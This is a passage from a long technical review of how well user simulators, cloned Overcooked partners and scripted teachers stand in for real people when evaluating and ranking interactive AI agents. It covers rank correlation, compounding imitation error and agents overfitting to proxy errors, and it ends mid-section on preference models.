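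Training on the right kind of conversation can make a simulator convincing. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on 87,677 technical-support chats from a telecommunications company. Sixteen volunteers compared pairs of conversations without knowing which were real. They rated the best model, which has only half a billion parameters, almost as realistic as real conversations (1103 and 1111 on the Elo scale used in chess), while GPT-4o-mini scored 845. Yet a classifier could tell the best model's conversations from real ones with 97.7% accuracy. Each conversation looked plausible, but as a group they differed from the real ones in ways the volunteers didn't notice. The researchers didn't test whether a support agent would score the same with the simulator as with customers.

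*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest evidence for trained simulators. Starting from the same small assistant, the researchers trained one version with a prompted simulator and another with a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat. To judge the resulting assistants, 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. The table also gives the assistants' scores in simulated conversations, which language models graded out of 100. The fine-tuned simulator in the table is a separate one that wasn't used in training.

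| Assistant | Score with the prompted simulator | Score with a separate fine-tuned simulator | Preferred by people to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Trained with the prompted simulator | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Trained with a fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

Training with the prompted simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people had no preference between the trained assistant and the original. They clearly preferred the assistant trained with real users' messages to the original, and it beat the other trained assistant in 57.3% of direct comparisons. In automatic tests, a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant, but larger prompted simulators brought no significant gain.

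Suh and colleagues would have got different results if they had relied on simulators for testing. The two trained assistants scored almost equally with the prompted simulator. With the separate fine-tuned simulator, the assistant that people preferred scored higher, but the other still showed a 12-point improvement that people didn't notice. The grading and the range of subjects could also have contributed to this discrepancy. Language models graded the simulated conversations, which covered many subjects, whereas the participants only worked on blog posts, stories and personal statements.

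Other work tests how well simulators judge an assistant. SimulatorArena, a 2025 benchmark, contains 909 conversations in which people worked with assistants on math tutoring or document writing and then rated them. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) reports that simulators given a user profile reach a correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings on this benchmark. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that trained simulators agree with these ratings better than prompted ones do. The simulators in that test only rated conversations that people had already had, so the test doesn't show whether they can hold a realistic conversation themselves.

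In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026), Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested both user simulators and the measures of their quality. They replayed real sessions in which people had asked an agent to build things such as websites and design files. They introduced ten faults into a simulated user, such as approving broken work, pursuing the wrong goal and favoring one agent. The simulator's score on the behavioral part of the User-Sim Index didn't reliably drop for any of the ten faults. Three other sets of measures each detected five or six.

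This was a different kind of task from customer service, but it is still a reason to be cautious about a difference of a few points on the index. The comparison between 63.6% success with people and 77.8% with a simulator doesn't depend on the index.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also compared six simulators on 351 sessions. Simulators built on newer models were still excessively helpful. One based on GPT-5.6 Terra included code in its messages 3.46 times as often as real users did. In one session, it told the agent which line to fix, when the real user had only complained that the program wasn't updating. In another case, a simulated user called the result "perfect" when one agent delivered a logo and a banner, and also when a different agent delivered only instructions for making them.

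No simulator was best on every measure. SimulatorArena's simulator, which uses GPT-5-mini, was best at ranking nine agents, putting 30 of the 36 pairs in the same order as a ranking based on real users' reactions. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 resembled real users more closely overall but got only 26 pairs right. MIMESIS-9B, which was trained to simulate users, had the lowest overall score. The same language model classified both the real and the simulated reactions, so any bias in that model could inflate the agreement between the rankings.

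### Simulators for breadth, people for a check

None of these researchers wants to replace every simulated test with a human one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. Developers should report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions stay the same. They should also use one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and another to evaluate it, for the same reason that Overcooked researchers use separate clones for training and testing.

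A small human test can catch large errors but not small ones. Suppose one agent succeeds with 64% of people and another with 74%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 330 conversations with each agent. If the second agent's rate is 70%, the number rises to about 960. Giving both agents the same tasks reduces these numbers somewhat. A test of this kind could have revealed the 14-point inflation on τ-bench, but it would often miss a difference of 2 or 3 points between two good agents. Even a large test will miss the 11-point gap that Seshadri and colleagues found if everyone in the human sample speaks Standard American English.

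Developers often only need to know which agent is better, and a simulator that shifts every agent's score by the same amount will still rank the agents correctly. The two large studies with people on τ-bench show that a simulator can make an agent's score too high or too low. But each study used a single agent, GPT-5.2 in one and GPT-4o in the other, so they don't show whether simulators rank agents correctly.

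## Whether proxies rank agents in the order people do

For choosing between agents, their order matters more than their scores. Uneven errors are what can spoil the order: if a clumsy proxy costs some agents 10 points and others 60, the developer may pick the wrong one. (Absolute scores still matter when the question is whether even the best agent is good enough to release.)

Agents' scores with people aren't very stable either. Liang and colleagues tested agents with people twice and report the superseded first results in an appendix. Six kinds of agent appear in both tests, each in two kitchens. Eleven of the 12 scores were lower the second time, one by 20 points (from 78 to 58), but in each kitchen only one pair of adjacent agents swapped ranks. A proxy can hardly predict scores that change this much between tests with people, but it might predict the order.

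### Spearman's coefficient

The usual measure of agreement between two orders is Spearman's coefficient. For each agent, take the difference d between its ranks in the two tests. With n agents and no ties,

r = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The coefficient is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. In both kitchens, the two tests by Liang and colleagues rank n = 6 agents and differ by one swap of neighbors, so Σd² = 1 + 1 = 2 and r = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. This gives only a rough idea of how well one test with people predicts another, because the researchers may have retrained some agents in between and some people may have taken part in both.

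### Five agents in two kitchens

Wang and colleagues report this coefficient for three kinds of substitute partner. They recruited 152 people and kept valid data from 145, each of whom played a one-minute game with seven agents in each of two Overcooked kitchens. The published ranks cover five of the agents:

- HSP, Yu and colleagues' method, which trains with partners much like ZSC-Eval's;
- MEP, which trains with a population of partners rewarded for acting differently from one another;
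- FCP, or Fictitious Co-Play, which trains with self-play agents at several stages of their training;
- COLE, which keeps adding partners to its population as it trains;
- plain self-play.

| Kitchen | Test partner | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Coordination Ring | Designed partners (ZSC-Eval) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
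| Coordination Ring | Cloned proxy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring | Self-play partners | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Counter Circuit | Designed partners (ZSC-Eval) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Counter Circuit | Cloned proxy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Counter Circuit | Self-play partners | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

The rank correlation in Counter Circuit is 0.60 because two agents swapped places. HSP ranked first with people and third with the clone, while MEP ranked third with people and first with the clone. The other three agents had the same rank in both, so Σd² = 4 + 4 = 8 and r = 1 − 48/120 = 0.60. A developer who relied on the clone would have picked MEP, and one who relied on self-play partners would have picked COLE, which came fourth with people.

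Five agents are too few to prove much. They can be ranked in 120 orders, five of which have a rank correlation of 0.90 or better with people's order: the identical order and the four that swap one pair of neighbors. A proxy that ranked agents at random would therefore do at least as well as the clone's 0.90 in Coordination Ring about 4% of the time. It would do at least as well as the clone's 0.60 in Counter Circuit in 21 of the 120 orders, or 17.5% of the time, so that result is weak evidence that the clone can rank agents at all.

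Including self-play also inflates the agreement. Self-play came last in all eight rankings, as expected from several years of research on its failures. Without it, the clone's agreement with people falls to 0.80 in Coordination Ring and 0.20 in Counter Circuit. Of the 24 possible orders of the remaining four agents, 11 would agree with people's ranking at least as well as 0.20. The designed partners still reach 0.80 in Coordination Ring and 1.00 in Counter Circuit.

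The order with people also differed between the two kitchens, again because HSP and MEP changed places, so the two human rankings agree at only 0.60. The human ranking from Coordination Ring therefore predicts the human ranking in Counter Circuit exactly as well as the clone does. With the clone, the order hardly changed between kitchens (0.90).

Wang and colleagues conclude that their designed partners come closest to human evaluation. In Coordination Ring, however, the designed partners and the clone produced identical orders, so the clone's disadvantage depends on the ranks of HSP and MEP in one kitchen. The researchers were also evaluating their own method, ZSC-Eval. There is no obvious sign of favoritism, since some of them had worked on COLE, which came fourth both with people and with the designed partners. Still, an independent repetition would be more useful than more precise figures,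 and it should include the two agents missing from the published ranks.

### Other papers with both tests

Few papers test the same agents with both a cloned proxy and people. The ones below all use Overcooked, and the 2019 study was the first of them.

| Study | Agents | Kitchens with clone / with people | Participants | Same winner? | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 3 | 5 / 5 | 60 | Yes, overall | Unclear |
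| Wang and colleagues | 5 | 2 / 2 | 145 | In one kitchen of two | No (0.90 and 0.60) |
| Liang and colleagues | 9 | 6 / 2 | 80 | No clear winner with the clone | No |
| *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* | 7 | 5 / 5 | 40 | Yes, in all five | No figures given |
| Zhang and colleagues | 6 | 5 / 2 | 73 | Yes | No figures given |

The same agent usually ranks first with proxies and with people, but in three of these studies that agent was the paper's own new one. Researchers are more likely to publish a method that wins both tests than one that does well with a clone but poorly with people, so published results probably overstate the agreement.

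*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* has the most consistent result. Its agent trains with partners that lose points for entering certain situations and so have to find other ways to do the job. This agent scored highest in all five kitchens, with the clone and with 40 people who played 35 one-minute games each. But an agent with a large lead will win almost any test. When the researchers paired each agent with separately trained agents of its own kind, this one again scored highest in four of the five kitchens and lost the fifth by 6 points (493 to 499), so a developer could have found the winner without any human data.

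Ranking the agents below the winner is a harder test. The paper reports the average number of soups that six of the agents delivered in games with people, which can be compared with the agents' average scores with separately trained partners.

| Agent | Soups per game with people | Average score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 2.9 | 279 |
| E3T | 2.6 | 126 |
| MEP | 2.1 | 108 |
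| FCP | 1.4 | 224 |
| GAMMA | 1.4 | 153 |
| Self-play | 1.2 | 154 |

E3T, which trains with a partner that sometimes acts at random, came second with people but fifth with other AI agents. The correlation between the two sets of results is close to zero, or about 0.3 if each kitchen counts equally. These AI partners are not clones, so the comparison is not evidence against clones in particular. But it shows that two tests can have the same winner and agree on little else, so studies that report only a matching winner are weak evidence that proxies rank agents as people do.

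Zhang and colleagues also found that the same agent ranked first with the clone and with people. Their agent trains in many kitchens with many partners. They averaged the clone results over five kitchens, but people played in only two of them, so even complete rankings would not be directly comparable.

### A difference the clone missed

Liang and colleagues provide the clearest case of a proxy test going wrong. Their method, GAMMA, learns a range of playing styles from recorded games by people or simulated agents, and draws a new partner from that range for each training game. A version called GAMMA-HA learns mainly from simulated games, then uses a small amount of human data to favor human-like partners.

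For agents trained only on simulated data, tests with the clone and tests with people broadly agreed. Adding GAMMA to three existing methods matched or improved their scores with the clone and raised all three scores with people in both kitchens. One of the gains with people was not statistically significant (76 to 81 for MEP in Counter Circuit, p = 0.64).

The proxy and human rankings differ for agents that learned from human data. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, GAMMA-HA and an ordinary clone-trained agent scored about the same when tested with a held-out clone. With people, GAMMA-HA averaged 91 points and the clone-trained agent 54. In a second kitchen, which adds tomatoes, the agents scored 93 and 85 with people, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.43). Liang and colleagues expected the clone test to be unreliable here because an agent trained with one clone can learn to exploit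 the weaknesses of another.

A developer who treated the clone's result as a tie and chose the clone-trained agent would have lost 38 points a game with people in Counter Circuit but only 8 in the tomato kitchen. Spearman's coefficient doesn't reflect this difference, because swapping two agents in the ranking has the same effect on it whether their scores are 1 point apart or 38. Researchers could also report how many points are lost with people by choosing the agent that scores highest with the proxy.

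Human rankings again differed between kitchens. The clone-trained agent came eighth of nine in Counter Circuit and third in the tomato kitchen, and agreement between the two rankings was only 0.58. So a proxy that ranks agents well in one kitchen still needs to be checked in another.

### TALENTS: designed partners and people

One of the larger recent user studies, with 119 participants, tested TALENTS, another Overcooked agent. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how TALENTS sorts partners into types and updates its guess about the current partner's type during a game. Neither that paper nor the longer *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports a test with a cloned proxy. Their simulated partners are agents rewarded for particular behaviors, similar to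 ZSC-Eval's, so the study is evidence about designed partners rather than cloned proxies.

The longer paper compares TALENTS with a GAMMA agent and with a plain best-response agent trained on a population. These simulated scores are from the three kitchens that people also played, with agents trained on the population used in the human study.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
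| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

TALENTS also scored significantly higher than both other agents with people across the three kitchens combined (F(2, 166) = 5.76, p = .003), which matches the overall result with designed partners. In Forced Coordination, however, the plain best-response agent did best in simulation. The papers give only the combined human result, so we can't tell whether people also did best with that agent in that kitchen.

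### When people's ratings and scores disagree

A team can score well even when the person has a bad experience. Liang and colleagues point out that people make up for a bad partner by doing the work themselves, which narrows the score gap between good and bad agents. They therefore asked participants to rate how well each agent coordinated with them.

The ratings mostly followed the scores, with two exceptions. CoMeDi, which trains with partners chosen for their incompatible habits, received high ratings in Counter Circuit although it came seventh of nine by score. In the tomato kitchen, people scored 85 with the clone-trained agent and 78 with a version that used GAMMA to model the same human data, but they rated the GAMMA version more favorably. The difference in scores was not quite significant (p = 0.07). An agent can score well without cooperating much, and one participant complained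 that the clone-trained agent "did everything by himself" and ignored onions left out for it.

The TALENTS results suggest a similar gap. People scored more with TALENTS than with either alternative, but the papers report significantly better ratings for fluency and trust only in comparison with the plain best-response agent, not with GAMMA. Too few people may have given ratings to show a difference from GAMMA. The degrees of freedom imply that the analysis included 86 participants for scores but only 64 for ratings.

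Other studies found no conflict. Zhang and colleagues report that their highest-scoring agent also did best on adaptability, frustration and interference, and the highest-scoring agent in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* had the best ratings for fluency and the fewest collisions per soup. Wang and colleagues found that participants' rankings generally matched the scores. But they had told participants to rank the agents by performance and showed the score on the screen throughout each game, so the study's design produced some of that agreement.

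Researchers can count collisions in games with a clone, but a clone can't report frustration. Developers who care about how an agent feels to work with need either people's ratings or a simulated measure that predicts those ratings. If they use a simulated measure, they have to test its predictions separately from the ranking by score.

### What a decisive comparison would need

Testing more agents would help most. By a standard approximation, which is crude for such small numbers, an observed coefficient of 0.90 from five agents is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.99. With 20 agents, the range narrows to about 0.75 to 0.96. The agents should include several of similar quality, because developers usually compare small improvements, and some that trained with clones, because a clone is most likely to overrate those. Some could be earlier checkpoints or versions of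 the same method with different settings, provided the analysis allows for how closely related they are.

All the agents would also have to play under one protocol. Results from separate papers can't be pooled, because a ranking applies only to the particular agents tested, and another study's versions of the same methods may rank differently. In Counter Circuit, people did slightly better with FCP than with MEP in the study by Wang and colleagues, but Liang and colleagues report 26 points for FCP and 76 for MEP. Liang and colleagues also found that adding GAMMA to three simulated-data methods raised all three methods' scores with people, but in the state-blocking study GAMMA delivered only half as many soups as the winner.

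In the TALENTS study, the game runs at ten steps a second, but people typically act three or four times a second, so the study slowed the agents down for the human games. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* warns that this may hurt an agent's long-term planning. If the slowdown hurts some agents more than others, the agents could rank differently with people than with proxies, even if the proxies copied human choices perfectly. Both kinds of partner should therefore play with the same versions of the agents, in the same kitchens, for the same time and at the same speed.

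Finally, the order itself needs an estimate of uncertainty. In Counter Circuit, three of the agents tested by Liang and colleagues averaged 59.7, 57.9 and 56.9 points with people, each with a standard error of about 1.4, so they could easily have finished in any order. A proxy that reversed those three and ranked the other six correctly would have a coefficient of 0.93, even though the human data can't show that it made a mistake.

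Researchers could estimate the uncertainty in the agreement between the human and proxy rankings by resampling. They would draw participants at random from the study, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original, then recompute the human ranking and its agreement with the proxy's. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a range for the agreement coefficient. They could also split the participants into two random halves and compare the halves' rankings. A proxy that agrees with people at 0.80 comes close to the agreement between people if the halves agree at 0.85, but falls well below it if they agree at 0.98.

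## Where a cloned partner misleads by construction

Some disagreements between clones and people come from chance and would shrink in a larger study. Others come from the way researchers make clones, and running more games with the same clone makes the estimate more precise without correcting these errors.

### How small slips add up

Even if a clone makes a bad move, one that no person would make, on only 1% of its steps, it will get through a 400-step game without one only about 2% of the time (0.99⁴⁰⁰ = 0.018). On average, it makes four bad moves per game if it recovers from each at once, but if it never recovers, about 303 of the 400 steps fall on or after the first bad move.

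Recovery is hard for a clone because it learned from people who rarely got into such trouble. One odd move takes it slightly outside its data, where its next move is more likely to be odd, which takes it further out. Researchers call this compounding error. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the damage can grow with the square of the length of the task. If a clone errs with average probability ε in the situations the demonstrator meets, then over T steps

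expected extra mistakes ≤ εT²

Suppose a clone has error rate ε in a game of T steps. On average, it makes at most εT mistakes while it is in situations covered by its training data, and each can spoil at most T steps, which gives a bound of εT² mistakes. With a 1% error rate and 400 steps, that is 1,600 mistakes, four times the number of steps in the game. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) therefore caps the bound at T. In a 400-step game, the capped bound allows a mistake at every step until the error rate falls below 1 in 400. At 1 in 10,000, it allows an average of 16 mistakes.

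This is the worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a milder bound, uεT, where u is the most one wrong move can add to the total loss if the demonstrator then takes over. With u = 5, the bound is 20 for the same clone. But here ε is the error rate in the situations the clone itself reaches, which ordinary cloning doesn't measure.

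Later theory is more encouraging, though less so for clones of people. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that with the cross-entropy loss, the shortfall in score need grow only linearly with the length of the game. The proof assumes a demonstrator who always makes the same move in the same situation. When the demonstrator's choices vary, as people's do, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, unless mistakes are easy to correct. These results also assume that the model could represent the demonstrator exactly. The Overcooked clones can't, because they don't remember earlier moves as players do. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggests that such a mismatch may be a more fundamental cause of compounding errors than a shortage of data. If so, more recordings of the same kind would help less than a better model.

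The problem may be worse for proxies of people who work beside robots. An Overcooked clone picks one of six actions, but a model of human movement has to choose from a continuous range. Errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

Most of this theory concerns a single learner, which leaves the situations covered by its demonstrations only through its own mistakes. An agent under test can push its partner outside them from the first move. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) prove that this can make even an exact copy of the demonstrated behavior misleading. They study a coordinator that recommends actions to a group of players. In their example, the demonstrations all follow one path, and the learned coordinator copies them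 exactly. When one player deviates, the game reaches a situation that no demonstration contains, where the copy may behave very differently from the original. A test with the copy can then misestimate how much a player gains by deviating, with an error proportional to the length of the game. Unlimited demonstrations wouldn't fix this, because none of them would include that situation.

In a proxy test, compounding error mostly lowers the scores of agents that play in unfamiliar ways, including ways that people would have coped with. It hurts agents less if they play like the recorded people or do most of the task themselves.

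The standard remedy is data aggregation, or DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced. The clone plays, a person says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the researchers add the answers to the training data, retrain the clone and repeat. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still lists DAgger as a standard method. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), Sriraman, Liu and colleagues note that methods of this kind often beat plain cloning in practice, regardless of what the theory implies.

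For a test partner, the clone should play these games with the agents under test, since those are the situations that matter, so each new agent needs new labels. Someone looking at a frozen kitchen scene may also answer differently from a player who has just bumped into the agent three times. Recording people in live games avoids that problem but costs more. Regularised reinforcement learning is cheaper, but where human data is missing, it bases the clone's behaviour on the scoring rule instead of on people. Developers who can't afford new recordings can at least report how often each agent took the clone far from its training data, and distrust low scores from those games.

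### The rule that frees a stuck clone

Another response is to patch the clone by hand. A script gave the 2019 clones a random move after three steps in one place. A clone often gets stuck because the agent is in its way. This is an important moment to test, but once the script takes over, the test measures how the agent copes with random movement.

Suppose an agent blocks a corridor and only one of the clone's six actions, stepping back, clears it. Once the rule takes over, the clone needs six random actions on average to get out of the way. A person might step back immediately or stand firm until the agent moved. A stubborn agent could therefore score higher or lower with the clone than with people, and you can't tell which from the score alone. As Carroll and colleagues describe the rule, it depends on the clone's position, so it could also interrupt a clone that was sensibly waiting for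 a soup to cook.

Researchers can check how much this matters by counting the moves that came from the rule in each agent's games and by repeating the test with a different rule. If the agents' order changes, the ranking depends on the choice of rule.

### One clone for many people

Even a clone that makes no errors can give the wrong test result, because it combines many people into one partner. Suppose half of all players always go left around a counter and half always go right. An agent meets the same player there ten times, and the pair scores a point each time the agent correctly predicts the player's side. A fixed agent that always expects left scores 10 with half the players and 0 with the rest, for an average of 5. An adaptive agent expects the player to repeat their last choice. It has an even chance of being right at the first meeting and is right at the other nine, so it averages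 9.5.

The recordings contain equal numbers of left and right turns, so a memoryless clone learns to give each a probability of one half. Because it chooses independently at every meeting, its previous choices don't help predict its next one. The better agent therefore loses its advantage, and both agents score 5.

Adding a third agent makes the result worse than a tie. This agent waits to see which way its partner goes rather than predicting anything, and waiting lowers its score by 0.2 points per meeting.

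| Agent | Average score with people | Average score with the clone |
|---|---|---|
| Always expects left | 5 | 5 |
| Expects the player's last choice | 9.5 | 5 |
| Waits every time | 8 | 8 |

A developer relying on the clone would choose the agent that waits, and lose 1.5 points per ten meetings with real players.

The clone hasn't failed at its training task here. Without a memory, no model can predict these players better. *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (2020) writes the general case as a weighted average. If players have a hidden type c, a clone trained without knowing the type learns, at best,

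clone(a | s) = Σ p(c | s) · π_c(a | s)

where π_c is the policy of players of type c. Unlimited data leads to the same average. The paper uses this effect as a defense against copying, by varying the demonstrator's hidden type so that a clone of the mixture does badly.

Real players are less extreme, but they have habits. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, cite psychological research showing that people tend to act consistently over time, and give the example of someone who walks to work by a longer route four days running. Boltzmann rationality, a common model of human choice, makes better options more likely but treats each choice as independent of earlier ones, so it still predicts the shorter route on day five.

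Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative assigns probabilities to whole policies instead of single choices:

p(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

J(π) is the policy's expected score, and a larger β makes high-scoring policies more likely. After each observed action, the model shifts probability toward policies that would have produced it, so it soon predicts the longer route. On the 2019 recordings in three kitchens, Boltzmann rationality predicted players' moves no better than guessing, while this model did nearly as well as a clone, although it was built using the scoring rule and no human data.

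A test partner built on this idea would draw one policy at the start of each game and keep it, because its habits need to stay the same throughout. Developers can do the same with recordings by cloning each player separately or by learning a range of playing styles, as Liang and colleagues do for training partners.

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained agents with partners drawn from their model. To their surprise, agents with a memory did about as well as agents without one. They suggest that agents with a memory may be harder to train. But they tested the agents with a cloned proxy, and the left-right example suggests another explanation. If that clone had no memory, like the one from 2019, its habits did not vary from game to game, so an agent would have gained little from being able to learn them.

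### When a memory repairs the clone

Giving the clone a memory completely fixes the problem in the left-right example. In the recordings, each player always repeats their previous choice, so a clone with memory learns to pick a side at random in the first meeting and then keep to it. Its average loss over ten meetings falls from 0.693 to 0.069, and the adaptive agent scores 9.5 with it, the same as with people.

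This works because the hidden difference between players is a habit. If the clone first goes left, it can correctly infer from that move that it should behave like a left-going player later. The same inference fails when the hidden difference is something the person knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's games, but never told where the prize is, has to pick a box at random. Because the chosen box always contained the prize in its training data, the model predicts with certainty that it will find the prize in whichever box it picked, and it is wrong half the time.

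A user simulator could make the same error. In recorded conversations, customers nearly always type the right order number, so a simulator that doesn't have the number may invent one and carry on as if it were correct. A real customer who was guessing would be ready to look it up.

Ortega and colleagues solve the box problem by having the model learn from the effects of its own actions but not from the fact that it chose them. In the left-right example, this would bring back the original fault, because the clone would ignore its own first turn and choose afresh every time. Researchers therefore need to know what kind of difference between players is missing from the recordings. If players differed in habit, the clone should use its past moves as a guide. If they differed in what they knew, it is better to record that information and give it to the clone.

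Memory also creates a new way for a clone to fail. People often repeat what they have just done, so a model can predict them well by copying the previous action. When such a clone acts on its own, it may keep repeating its last move. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) calls this latching, and the title of *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) refers to imitators of this kind. The risk is serious in Overcooked, where players spend about half their time waiting, because a clone that has learned to keep waiting may never move again. Prediction loss can be low despite this fault, because it is measured on histories in which a person made the previous moves. Letting the clone play and then correcting it, as in DAgger, works better because the clone learns from histories it produced itself.

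### People learn during a game

So far, the players in the left-right example have never changed their behavior. Suppose instead that after a wrong prediction, they go the way the agent expected. The fixed agent now averages 9.5, because every player learns to go left. The adaptive agent drops to 5, because if its first prediction is wrong, it switches its prediction just as the player switches direction, and this repeats every round. Real people would presumably break the pattern eventually. With the memoryless clone, both agents still score 5.

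A clone of this kind doesn't learn its partner's habits, so testing with it doesn't reward predictability. The tests therefore favor flexible agents, including those trained with clones, over rigid self-play agents that people could get used to. They also overrate erratic agents. People can't learn the habits of an agent that picks its route at random, but this doesn't lower the agent's score with a clone, which wouldn't have learned a regular agent's habits either.

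The same problem affects training. As Carroll and colleagues point out, an agent that trains with a clone can't discover that people adapt, so it never learns to take advantage of their adaptation. For example, it has no reason to signal early in the game which pot it intends to use.

The clone needs a memory to fix this, but memory is not enough, because the recordings it is trained on must also show people learning. Games between two people show each adjusting to another person, which may be quite different from adjusting to an agent that never gives way. The best data would come from people who play several games in a row with one agent. Those games would also be a useful check, because if people's scores rise much faster with one agent than with another, a memoryless clone will underrate the first.

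Short tests with people can also miss this. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, each person had only 200 steps with each agent, which leaves little time to learn its habits. Participants in the 2019 study played five 400-step games with a single agent.

### Few games, and only the good ones

A current proxy can be trained on little data. Zhang and colleagues trained each of their test clones on only three to five of the 2019 games. With two players and about 1,200 steps per game, that is 7,200 to 12,000 recorded choices per clone. The networks are also as small as those used in 2019.

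The number of choices matters less than the number of people. Five games contain at most ten players, and three games at most six. If one person in ten has a habit, there is a 35% chance that none of ten players has it and a 53% chance that none of six does. Running thousands of games with the clone will shrink the error bars but won't add people to the recorded data. Researchers can check how much the results depend on the choice of players by making several test clones, each from a different random selection of the recorded games, and reporting how much the agents' scores and ranking vary among them.

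The 2019 recordings leave out the lowest-scoring pairs, which further narrows the range of behavior a clone can learn. Agents that need a competent partner will therefore tend to score too high when tested with the clone. The clone also has fewer examples of people recovering from bad situations, which makes compounding error worse.

A single clone has roughly one level of skill, so it can't test whether an agent adjusts to its partner's skill. Zhang and colleagues' agent does this by estimating its partner's skill during the game and acting on the estimate. In one scene in Coordination Ring, the upper pot needs one more onion and the nearest pot needs two. With a well-trained AI partner, the agent tends to use the nearest pot, apparently expecting the partner to bring the last onion. With a poorly trained one, it more often walks to the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking.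 When people played, those whom the agent's internal state marked as most skilled also reported the most experience with the game. Researchers could keep the weak games, sort players by score and clone each group separately, but with three to five games per kitchen, they would have very little data to divide.

### Recordings from the same players

Separate games for training and testing still come from the same pool of players, who joined through the same website, read the same instructions and played only with one another. An agent trained on half of these games has an advantage when paired with a clone trained on the other half, and may lose that advantage with other people.

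Suppose that 80% of the recorded players go clockwise around Coordination Ring, but only 50% of the wider public do. An agent that learned from the recordings to expect clockwise traffic will be right 80% of the time with the test clone and 50% of the time with the public. Another agent, trained without human data, handles either direction 65% of the time. The first agent would therefore score 15 points higher than the second with the test clone, but 15 points lower with the public.

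This advantage can arise in any comparison that mixes agents trained on the recordings with agents trained only in simulation, as Liang and colleagues' does. It is absent from Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, where all the agents trained with AI partners. Part of the advantage may be legitimate, because knowing the recorded players' habits is a real skill if the eventual users resemble them. To find out whether the advantage carries over to other people, researchers need a test clone made from different players, ideally recruited in another way by another group. Until they have one, they should rank agents that used the recordings separately from those that didn't.

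### Agents that learn the clone's errors

Shared habits give an agent an advantage automatically. Reinforcement learning can also find behavior that works only because the clone is wrong. For example, 100 strategies might all score 150 with people, while their scores with the clone contain random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The strategy that looks best would then score about 175 with the clone, although it is no better than the others. Searching more strategies increases this overestimate, so the best of 10,000 would score almost 189.

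The clone's errors are largest in situations far from the recordings, and Yang and colleagues point out that an agent training for its best response has an incentive to explore those situations. For example, an agent could in principle exploit the rule for stuck clones by learning that blocking the clone for three steps gets it out of a bad position. This would work with every clone that has the same rule, but it would only annoy a person.

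Testing an agent with a separate clone removes only the misleading results caused by errors unique to the clone it trained with. Clones made with the same inputs, the same kind of network and the same patches probably share many other errors.

Developers can exploit a proxy's errors without training on it. If they build 50 versions of an agent and keep the one that scores highest with the test clone, they have searched for the clone's errors as training would, but more slowly. The Hanabi challenge guards against this by hiding its proxies and allowing one run per key. When the proxy is public, developers can hold back a second one, preferably built by another method, and use it once, to test the version they chose.

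The most informative check is to have people play with the agent that scored highest with the clone. If its score drops much more than the other agents' scores do, it has probably learned something about the clone that isn't true of people. Recordings of those games are then the most useful data for retraining the clone, because they show what people do in the situations where the clone was wrong.

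## What scripted teachers miss in reward-learning benchmarks

Cloned partners go wrong partly because they learn from too few people in too few situations. Most reward-learning benchmarks avoid this problem by using scripted teachers, which need no human data. A script's answers are free and instant, but a method that works well with the script may work less well with people.

### How a script answers a preference question

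A preference learner asks which of two clips is better, updates its estimated reward, trains the agent for that reward and then asks about new clips. To connect rewards with choices, most systems assume the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

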